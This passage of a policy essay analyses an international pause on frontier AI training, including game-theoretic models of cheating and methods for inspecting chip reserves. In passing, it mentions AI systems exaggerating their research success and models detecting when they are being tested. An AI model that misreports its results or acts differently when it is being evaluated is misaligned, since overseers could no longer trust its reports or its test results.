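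A follow-up to that test is more relevant to a restart, because a returning team would have its old methods on file. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 knew the human method from their training data but still fell short of its results. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 abandoned it after several failed experiments. A written method was therefore not enough for the models to reproduce the result. A state with few experts left would also struggle to notice when an AI exaggerated its success.

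Models do better when the goal is precise. In a project described by IFP, Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had about as much time. But on ordinary office work, none of the six models in Hong (2026), *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

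As of December 2026, AI could probably make up for much of a team's shrinkage, but not for the loss of nearly all its experienced people. That could change quickly, since OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months. A state that stored its best models would also keep their research skills, which do not fade during a pause.

### Why delaying one run changes so little

A recent delay at Anthropic is a small test of what a pause does. The company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, who said the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and called the delay very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

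The AI Futures Project modeled the six-week delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is a slight underestimate, but the postponement would still be much shorter than the delay.

Delaying a training run by six weeks would set Anthropic's research back by less than six weeks, because research continues in the meantime. Its engineers still have their existing models and can use the chips for experiments, but they lose the extra help the new model would have given them. If that model would have made research 5% faster than the best existing model does, six weeks without it would set research back by about 5% of 42 days, or two days. The run will also start with better training methods. If methods improve threefold a year, six weeks of work reduces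 the compute needed for a given result by about 12%.

Lifland expects more from a waiting period, during which a lab may not use a new model for capabilities research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period. In the project's model, applying this to every new model as AI took over research would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A period of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These delays are longer because the rule repeatedly slows the help each model gives its successor.

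An agreement that stopped only large training runs would have the same weakness as Anthropic's delay. Limits on compute for experiments, which both Lifland and Tadepalli favor, would slow research much more, but they would also weaken the skills a defense ministry wanted to keep in reserve.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

The length of a training run, like Iran's breakout time, is the amount of work required divided by the rate at which the available machines can do it, and inspectors can count chips much as they counted centrifuges. Stored weights are a little like partly enriched uranium, because a state that has them has already done much of the work. In both fields, a country with its machines installed and its staff at work can move far faster than one with the same machines in crates.

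The comparison fails partly because AI speeds up its own development. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's acceleration from growing over the next year. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it will compound is very uncertain, and Epoch AI's test gives some reason to doubt it. Still, a rival that knows a state would need four months to produce its first new model can infer little about how soon the second would follow.

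AI has no equivalent of the 27.8 kg of weapons-grade uranium that defined a successful breakout for Iran. The obvious candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that it misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it. A fixed number of FLOP would also go out of date. Nesov guesses that methods developed since Fable 5.0 have cut the compute needed to match it from 3 × 10^26 FLOP to 10^26. A six-month breakout time calculated from the older figure might be closer to four months, and inspectors who did not know about the new methods would have no reason to correct it.

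## Whether response time shrinks during a pause

A state that needs four months to resume frontier training is safe only if its rival needs longer than that to overtake it. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates that the time the rival needs shrinks during a pause, even while both countries keep their promises. In the main example of *Agreements Have a Clock*, by month 19 it is so short that neither government would pay for the inspections needed to prevent cheating.

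The example has a leader and a follower six months behind. They agree to stop improving their models for 36 months, starting when the leader's AI can automate machine-learning engineering. Both keep doing safety research, serving customers and installing chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) had already used the same model of AI progress to study limits on a single lab.

### How a follower catches a leader that has stopped

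Gan uses *diffusion* to mean the progress the follower absorbs from the leader, and assumes that it closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. The rest of the follower's progress comes from its own research, which depends on its computing power.

In a simplified version with steady research, the follower starts 100 points behind. To stay six months behind a moving leader, it has to gain 100 points every six months, or 16.7 a month. Suppose 3.4 of those come from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion. Once the leader stops, the follower's own research still adds 3.4 points a month, but diffusion shrinks along with the gap. After six months, 31 points remain and diffusion adds only about four a month, so the follower draws level after 12 months instead of six.

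The general formula for the catch-up time is ln(1 + u) / δ, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. In the simplified version, δ is 0.133 and u is 3.9, which gives 12 months. Gan's full model also lets research speed up as models improve and compute grows. When Gan fits it to the same six-month lag and 12-month catch-up, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

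Both of those inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). The paper puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and methods. Epoch AI's measurements support the lead estimate. They show that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Nobody has measured the 12-month catch-up time, since the United States has never halted. It implies that diffusion supplies 58% of China's progress if the true lead is eight months, and 94% if the lead is four months.

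### Why the time falls while the gap stays the same

During the pause neither country's best model improves, so anyone comparing the two models would still see a six-month lead. But both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months and that research needs four times as much compute to go twice as fast. A secret program that starts a year into the pause can therefore do its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day. Diffusion does not speed up, so the catch-up time after one year falls by less than half, from 12 months to 8.6. After two years it is 5.7 months.

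An inspection standard that works at the start of a pause can therefore become useless later. Suppose inspectors commit to finding any violation within ten months. They will catch one that begins on the first day in time, but if the follower starts cheating in month 12, it will have been ahead for more than a month by the time they find out.

### When cheating would pay

Gan gives each country a payoff for each of four outcomes to work out how much inspection an agreement needs. A government values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control if both countries pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country develops stronger AI, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Development subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2.

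| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It cheats and the other never responds (T) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A government that cheats gets a payoff of 3.2 if its rival finds out too late, and 1.0 if the rival finds out in time and restarts. With a 32% chance of timely discovery, cheating is worth an average of 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, which is what the government would get by keeping the agreement. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they are far from certain to detect it.

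Gan measures monitoring by the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover an ongoing violation. Discoveries come at random, so a longer response window gives inspectors a better chance of making one in time. The minimum monitoring rate that deters cheating is ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] divided by the window in months, so halving the window doubles the required rate. With these payoffs, the logarithm is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383.

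An agreement is worth C − R, or 1.5, more than a race, so no government would spend more than that on protecting it. Gan sets the cost of one unit of monitoring at 27 for each country, so the most monitoring either would accept is 1.5 / 27, or 0.056 discoveries a month.

At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, and deterrence requires inspectors to discover violations at a rate of 0.383 / 12, or 0.032 a month. At that rate they would take 31 months on average to discover a violation. The monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64, which is still better than the 1.0 it would get from a race. At month 24 the window is 5.7 months and the required rate is 0.067 a month, which reduces the payoff by 1.80, to 0.70. Inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than accept that much monitoring.

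| Month of the pause | Window (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Cost to each country | What is left of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The break-even window is 0.383 / 0.056, or 6.9 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls to that level at month 18.9. Before then an agreement is possible but not assured, because both governments will race if each expects the other to.

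### What moves the deadline

| Change to the main example | Last month at which an agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
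| Diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's progress, not 81% | 8.0 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% | 2.5 |
| Diffusion supplies none | Never |

How long the agreement can hold depends heavily on monitoring cost. If that cost halves, the agreement can hold until month 31.8, when so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up.

Safety research helps by making the agreement more valuable. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe after a 36-month pause falls by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%, if the follower does as much safety research as the leader. In the game, a cut of that size raises the payoff for cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Each government then has less reason to cheat and will pay more for monitoring, so the agreement survives a window as short as 5.4 months. Inspectors would have to verify the safety research too, but it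 is still worthwhile if verification adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

A follower with more compute shortens the pause because it relies less on diffusion and more on its own research, which does not fade as it approaches the leader. The main example may therefore allow too long a pause. Its follower does research at 13% of the leader's pace. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so that pace implies only 1.7% of the leader's compute. Under the estimates behind Plan A, China has about a tenth as much compute as the United States, so its research would run at about 32% of the American pace if it used its chips equally well. Gan gives a deadline of month 8.0 for a follower at 27% of the leader's pace and month 2.5 for one at 42%, holding the six-month lag and the follower's initial speed fixed.

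When two countries have equally good models, whichever one cheats is immediately ahead. If any lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. Gan therefore asks how large a lead a cheater would need. If six months of full-speed progress would be decisive, no agreement can hold. If it would take 12 months, an agreement can last until month 12.4, and if it would take 18, until month 22.8.

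However, Gan's figure for compute growth looks high, and slower growth would make the deadline later. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year, while Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold over the latest year. Epoch AI also reports that the compute in newly sold chips has grown at a similar rate since 2024. If compute grew 2.6-fold a year and the starting lag and catch-up time stayed the same, Gan's equations would give a deadline of about month 26. *AI 2040* expects even slower growth during Plan A's five-year pause, between 25% and 100% a year. At 100% the deadline would be about month 35, and at 25% the pause would end before the deadline.

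The deadline would disappear if compute stopped growing, since a secret program would gain nothing by waiting. This is an argument for the limits on chip production in Scher and colleagues' draft and for the hardware freeze that Forethought leans toward. However, Gan's model leaves out improvements in methods during the pause. If permitted research made training more efficient, the window would shrink even with a fixed number of chips.

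### What this means for a reserve

Gan does not model a reserve, so its effects have to be inferred. Each month the leader needs to restart brings the deadline forward by about four months. By the previous section's estimates, preparing chips that are already serving users would take one month, which would put the deadline at month 14.8. Stored chips with a powered building ready would take one to three months, which would put the deadline between month 14.8 and about month 7. A country that had let its team disperse would need six to 12 months. It could not support an agreement even on the first day, when the window is only about five months longer than the minimum. At least in this model, a defense ministry therefore has a good case for insisting on keeping its engineers employed.

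The same readiness in the follower has the opposite effect. Compute doubles every six months, so doubling a secret program's compute has the same effect as extending the pause by six months. A reserve that quadrupled the compute the follower could use in secret would bring the deadline forward by a year, from month 18.9 to month 6.9.

Suppose a treaty lets both countries keep a reserve. The leader's reserve cuts its restart time from three months to almost nothing, which by itself would move the deadline from about month 7 to month 19. But if the follower's reserve quadruples the compute it could use in secret, the deadline returns to month 7, and the leader has paid for a reserve without making the agreement more durable.

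This result depends on the follower being able to use its reserve secretly. Chips that inspectors watched closely would help the follower respond to cheating but add little to a secret program. Keeping the chips at a few declared sites might also make monitoring cheaper, which is one of the most effective ways to extend the deadline.

The deadline also depends on how the reserves are divided. In the main example, each country expects half of the strategic control. If the leader expects 55%, the follower has less to gain from the agreement and more reason to cheat, so the deadline falls to month 10.8. At 60% it falls to month 2.9, and by the same formulas no agreement could begin if the leader expected more than about 62%. A reserve meant to restore America's ten-to-one lead in chips could easily push its expected share past that limit and make China more likely to cheat.

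Schelling thought a country's latent nuclear capacity should be described as a schedule of how many weapons it could produce by what date. As a comparison, he said Switzerland had no real army but could have one the day after it decided to. He also suggested that disarmed states might deter one another by making it known that they would promptly answer any rearmament. Gan's model supports that idea, but in the model both countries' schedules get shorter as chips accumulate. A reserve that the negotiators considered safe when they signed could be dangerous two years later without growing, if the country's other chips had multiplied and some could be used in a secret program.

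A fixed end date would limit the danger of late cheating, since a follower that started near the end would not have time to catch up. But Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to expand, and that the limits might also have to cover those preparations. Such preparations would leave each side with its data centers ready and its staff recalled in the final months, as a country would be just before a breakout.

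### Doubts about the model

Gan chose the payoffs and acknowledges that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The deadline is quite sensitive to these values. If control is worth 6 instead of 4, the same formulas give a deadline of about month 12, and if it is worth 3, about month 30. A defense ministry that accepted Hendrycks and colleagues' argument about a permanent lead would use a high value for control and find fewer agreements worth signing.

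The game also treats a country as having lost its strategic position once its rival passes it, although the rival might not win the race. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months. The leader is still first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. When it restarts, it has 64 times as much compute as when it stopped, so it covers in under four months what would have taken 18. The follower's breakout is decisive only if it can use its temporary lead to do something lasting, such as disabling the leader's data centers.

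That late sprint would be the sudden burst of progress that Forethought fears if chips pile up during a pause. So a leader with a large reserve might win the race under the conditions the pause was meant to prevent.

A defense ministry would probably worry more about how often cheating would succeed. At the minimum level of monitoring, a government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of avoiding discovery until it was too late. Deterrence works in the model because governments weigh the odds correctly and decide not to cheat. If one of them misjudged the odds, or valued victory more than its rival thought, and cheated, the victim would more likely than not find out too late. Cutting the chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth. Even if both countries spent the agreement's full worth of 1.5, cheating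 would still have a 51% chance of success. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs required that successful cheating not seriously upset the military balance, which is a much stricter condition than Gan's.

Several other simplifications probably make the deadline look later than it would be. In the model, inspectors never raise false alarms, monitoring costs money but reveals no military secrets, and the leader always has 12 months to exploit its own breakout. If growing compute shortened that time too, and 12 months of full-speed progress were decisive, the deadline would be month 12.4. If both governments expected the agreement to fail at month 19, they would also value it less at month 18 than Gan assumes, and each would have a reason to cheat first. However, Gan notes that governments that expected to renew an agreement repeatedly might cooperate more readily.

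The most troubling result for supporters of a reserve is that its owner might not use it. The game assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, but Gan's simulation of the same scenario gives 80% for a race that begins at the start of the pause. Restarting is then worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8, or −0.2, which is always less than the value of waiting. A leader that discovered cheating would therefore do nothing, and a follower that knew this would not be deterred, however good the inspections were. Only after 6.1 months of safety research is a race safe enough for the threat to restart to be credible. An agreement can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Gan also tries a lower estimate of 28%. The threat is then credible from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth so little that the agreement can hold only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

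Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reach a more hopeful conclusion with a simpler model. They set the value of keeping an agreement at 1. Cheating is unattractive if the product of three numbers is less than 1: the value of winning, the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the chance that the first to cheat wins. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as the first to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%. Aarne and Petrie expect fast detection to keep the first cheater's chance near 50%, though the shrinking window in Gan's model would raise it over time.

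Like Forethought, they worry that the collapse of an agreement that relies on verification alone could start an extremely rapid race. They add that this danger might make such an agreement more stable, because governments would be more afraid to break it.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that a country always responds once it detects cheating. In Gan's model, a country responds only if racing is better for it than waiting, so it will not respond to cheating if a race would be dangerous enough. A reserve would deter a rival only if the rival believed that the reserve's owner, having lost the agreement, would choose to enter a race that both governments had signed the agreement to avoid.

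## Whether a permitted reserve can be told apart from a violation

In Gan's model, a reserve makes an agreement last longer only if the follower cannot use its own reserve in secret. Inspectors would have to know what each country holds in reserve and notice quickly when a country starts using it. Both tasks are hard because a reserve and a breakout involve the same chips, engineers and code.

### What makes a limit checkable

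Inspection is easiest when permitted and forbidden uses of a technology look different from the outside. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) takes this idea, called *distinguishability*, from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who pair it with *integration*, or how deeply a technology is embedded in military and civilian life. High integration makes inspections riskier for the host, because inspectors who come to check one thing see many others.

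Missile silos are much easier to inspect than biotechnology because they are large, fixed in place and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons agents, and the plant around it may contain many trade secrets. This is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, although disputes over export controls and biodefense also contributed to the failure of negotiations to create one.

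An enrichment plant looks much the same whether it supplies reactors or bombs, but nuclear technology has few other uses, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets from their nuclear industry, but they also thought inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

Governments can sometimes make permitted and prohibited uses of a technology easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its missiles and its space program. The Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known pads, and the two countries agreed to limit missiles without inspectors.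 Scher and colleagues note that the 1991 START treaty required this separation by banning intercontinental missiles from space-launch sites.

Daley places the hardware for frontier training between missile silos and biotechnology in how easily outsiders can monitor it. Outsiders can find a large cluster because it uses a great deal of power and needs heavy cooling. But the same cluster may serve customers, analyze intelligence and support weapons programs, and outsiders can't tell which. The rest of a state's latent training capacity is closer to biotechnology, since a training method can be stored on a laptop and needs no large facility that outsiders could find.

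### Why the access that reassures one side exposes the other

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating unattractive without revealing so much that the monitoring side could gain by attacking or by building up its own forces. When no level of access meets both requirements, the two sides cannot agree, even if an agreement would leave both better off.

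Their model shows how a reserve affects the need for monitoring. Suppose that a cheater has a chance λ of finishing its new weapon each month, and that inspectors have a chance τ of noticing the attempt if it has not finished. Trying costs k a month. Success is worth G more to the cheater than being punished, and the most that the agreement can offer it for complying is S. Ignoring the discount for later gains, inspectors deter cheating if

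[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

With invented values of S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, a cheater with a 5% chance of finishing each month is deterred if inspectors have about a 5% chance of noticing. If the cheater's chance of finishing rises to 10%, inspectors need a 22% chance of noticing, and at 20% they need more than 62%. A reserve therefore sharply raises the monitoring an agreement needs, because it speeds up a breakout. The other side's reserve lowers the monitoring needed, because it makes success less valuable. If it cut G, the value of success, from 40 to 25, about a 6% chance of noticing would deter a cheater with a 10% chance of finishing.

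Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of it would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. In practice it reveals much more. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors because it thought the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections because it feared German rearmament, but Britain resisted them because they might have revealed its own military weaknesses.

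How many secrets a country reveals by being transparent about its reserve depends largely on what else is at the site. A warehouse of unplugged chips contains few secrets apart from its location and the number of chips, while a data center that runs a military's software contains many. Transparency therefore conflicts least with security for the part of a reserve that a country can keep in locked storage.

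### Chips in sealed storage

Inspectors could start checking stored chips with existing tools. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes teams that visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. The IAEA has long done similar work for nuclear material, and the paper cites its figures of more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras in use. No treaty body has yet run such a system for AI chips.

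Counting chips is easier than measuring plutonium at a plant like Rokkasho, because chips come in whole units and there is no measurement error. Inspectors could also check only a random sample of the stored servers. Suppose a country declares 500,000 chips in 62,500 servers of eight chips each but has secretly replaced 1% of the servers with empty cases, freeing 5,000 chips. A random check of 300 servers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one empty case. If the country had replaced only 0.1% of the servers, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance of detection.

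The draft by Scher and colleagues would close some other gaps. A state would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and inspectors could watch the move. Broken or surplus chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, so a state could not remove chips from its count and still keep them. If inspectors could not determine what chips were being used for, the owner would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

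Inspectors can use a seal to tell whether someone has opened a store of chips, but not why. A defense ministry would want to test its chips and replace old ones, and each visit would give it a chance to prepare for a breakout. A treaty could deal with this by making any unannounced opening a violation, whatever the reason. Inspectors would then have to detect the opening but not judge its purpose.

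By the earlier estimates, a country with stored chips and a powered building ready would need four to six months to produce a new frontier model. If inspectors checked the seals every week, a rival would have most of that time to respond. But a rival that can count the chips also knows where to bomb them. This is a problem for plans like the AI Futures Project's, in which cold storage is meant to be beyond a rival's reach.

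### Chips that are serving users

Chips in service are harder to check because inspectors have to know what the chips are being used for. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which a data center records how it has used its chips, inspectors verify the records, and the owner shows that too little unexplained chip time remains for a prohibited run.

How thorough this accounting must be depends on the training limit. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. To rule out a hidden run above the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors would have to account for 99.7% of the chip time. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, they would have to account for only about two-thirds. A low limit lengthens a breakout, but it also makes it much harder to prove that nobody has exceeded the limit.

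Inspectors could verify the records by rerunning a sample of the declared work and comparing the results. They would need a data center that both sides trusted to keep the owner's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart think would be hard to achieve.

They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast internal links but a very slow link to the outside, which would be enough for serving users but not for a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code, and owners could probably limit the connections with small changes to existing equipment. Engineers would have to replace the links before training, which might add months to a restart. That delay is a drawback for a defense ministry, but it helps inspectors, who could see the work going on.

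Monitoring devices built into or attached to the chips would be less intrusive. In one design, a secure processor compares a chip's memory with the declared workload, and a protective case destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and expected ideal versions to take two to five years. Among experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, optimists expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought a system that rival states could rely on was impossible.

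Recent chips offer *confidential computing*, which lets two parties run agreed code on private data and see only the final result. The board doubts that it would withstand every attack a state could mount. Scher and Thiergart found that most of the methods they reviewed were years from use, but they argue that inspectors with enough physical access could often make up for immature technology.

That access would be hardest to get at military sites. Scher and colleagues would allow lighter checks there, with more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners. Armed forces would probably insist on something like this. But a rival would be most suspicious of these sites, and Scher and colleagues admit that unequal rules might make the agreement look unfair.

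### Staff, data and methods

A reserve also includes people who know how to train a frontier model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that researchers are obeying limits on their work or to make violations less likely. Some have long been used in other fields. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, and a treaty body could also offer asylum to their families. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff. It also lets a member country demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another, though none has ever done so.

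Other methods look weaker. Lie detectors are unreliable. Statements signed by several employees are easy to collect but would not stop a competent state from cheating. AI systems could read a company's code and flag prohibited research without revealing its secrets, but inspectors would have to confirm that the systems saw all the code and that nobody had tricked them.

Scher considers a ban on frontier research, which would make such work illegal and probably shameful, and guesses that the worldwide effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. A reserve would complicate the ban by giving some of the most capable researchers a lawful reason to stay together and practice. Their rehearsals would produce code, logs and small training runs that resembled those of a violation, so inspectors would have to judge the content of the work instead of just detecting it.

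Early research can also take place on clusters too small to monitor, but researchers still have to test their ideas at scale, because many that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Scher therefore recommends checking all training code on monitored clusters for undeclared methods. This would help with a reserve, because a country that had secretly improved its methods would want to use them on the reserve's chips.

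Data leaves inspectors the least to examine. Researchers have proposed ways to prove which data trained a model, but these methods need more work and would not reveal a cleaned dataset sitting unused on a drive. Testing models for unexplained improvements could show that something had happened, but a state could withhold its best model, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

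Monitoring people will become less useful as AI takes over more research. Scher points out that a secret project would then need only computers, which makes hidden data centers the hardest problem.

### Chips that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement of a hardware agreement into three jobs: controlling known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Inspectors who doubt what a known data center is doing can have its power cut, and the few companies that make advanced chips can record where each new one goes, but neither method helps with a building that nobody knows about.

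Satellites can usually find a site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws around 10 megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment. One automated search of satellite images found every data center in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. Smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. This result comes from a single open study, so intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

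Sales records narrow the search. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too. About a million would still be unaccounted for, though some of these probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide.

Their analysis leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. A government that wanted to hide chips could interfere with the domestic search for them, which is a good reason not to rely on that search alone.

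### Three inspections or seven

The last obstacle is political. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the US wanted seven. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors because seismometers could not always distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, but each visit was also an opportunity to spy. Daley argues that each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed about other issues, and the treaty they signed that summer did not cover underground tests.

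The dispute was harder to settle because nobody knew how practical it would be to muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed the conditions that would make this easiest, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught. Daley expects the same argument over AI, with opponents citing every imaginable way around a limit as proof that inspectors can never verify compliance.

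In Daley's account, this doubt and the fear of spying reinforce each other. Inspectors who checked a cluster could learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. A government that feared this would restrict their access. Its rival would then be less certain that it was complying, and skeptics in the rival's capital would demand more intrusive inspections, which would increase the fear of spying. Better AI analysis would help catch violations, but it would also extract more secrets from harmless-looking records, including old ones that inspectors had kept.

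A reserve would be especially vulnerable to this cycle because its value depends on how fast its owner can use it. But the owner would not want to hide everything, since a threat to restart deters a rival only if the rival knows about it. A government might want its rival to know that it could resume training in four months, but be very unwilling to reveal which power line, if cut, would stop that training.

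Daley proposes *filterability*, which means designing inspections to separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and letting the inspected country check what leaves the site. Researchers have measured and reduced unwanted leaks of information in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state. Daley also wants both sides to test methods together before they commit to negotiating positions. Scientists spent two decades doing this for the nuclear test ban, but an AI agreement could not wait that long.

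Daley bases the argument on a weaker agreement than a pause. The United States and China would keep training models of any size, but each would declare in advance every run above a set amount of compute and let the other monitor it. Neither would need a reserve because neither would have stopped training, and each would gain only some protection against surprise.

A country that expected a short lead to become permanent would have no reason to give its rival that warning. The monitoring would also have to work fast. Daley says the system would provide "information, not a warning" if inspectors found an undeclared run only after its owner had copied the finished model.

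### What each rule for a reserve asks of inspectors

A treaty that stops frontier training could ban reserves, require countries to declare and seal them, or leave them unmentioned. All three options would require checks on chips in service, but they differ in what else inspectors would need to see.

| Rule | What inspectors need to see | What an undeclared store of chips would mean |
|---|---|---|
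| Ban reserves | Every large cluster, and enough about its owner's business to show that none of it is spare | A violation |
| Declare and seal | The number of sealed chips, the seals and every opening | A violation |
| Leave unregulated | Large training runs only | Perhaps a lawful reserve |

A ban on reserves would require giving inspectors the most access. Companies build ahead of demand, so inspectors would have to study customers, contracts and sales forecasts to decide whether a half-empty data center was a reserve. A ban would also make small hidden stocks of chips matter more. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few secret weapons change the balance less. Similarly, 10,000 hidden chips would matter a great deal if nobody else had chips available for training, but would add only 2% to a declared reserve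 of 500,000.

Leaving reserves unregulated would expose the fewest secrets, so governments might accept it most readily. But inspectors who found a warehouse full of chips could not tell whether its owner had broken the agreement until training began. With 500,000 chips, the main run and final tests might take only two months, so the other side would lose the earlier months of warning that a broken seal would have given.

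Declaring and sealing a reserve gives inspectors the clearest thing to look for and requires little access to anything else. It would also keep monitoring fairly cheap. In Gan's model, halving the cost of monitoring lets an agreement hold for about a year longer. The drawback for a defense ministry is that a sealed reserve would take longer to restart.

A country with many other chips in service, however, could start a prohibited training run on some of those and leave every seal intact. At the end of 2025 the United States probably had roughly 13 million H100-equivalents in service, about 25 times as many as in a sealed reserve of 500,000. Sealing a reserve would therefore make an agreement much safer only if inspectors could also prevent the chips in service from being used for training, for example by checking that the links between them stayed slow.
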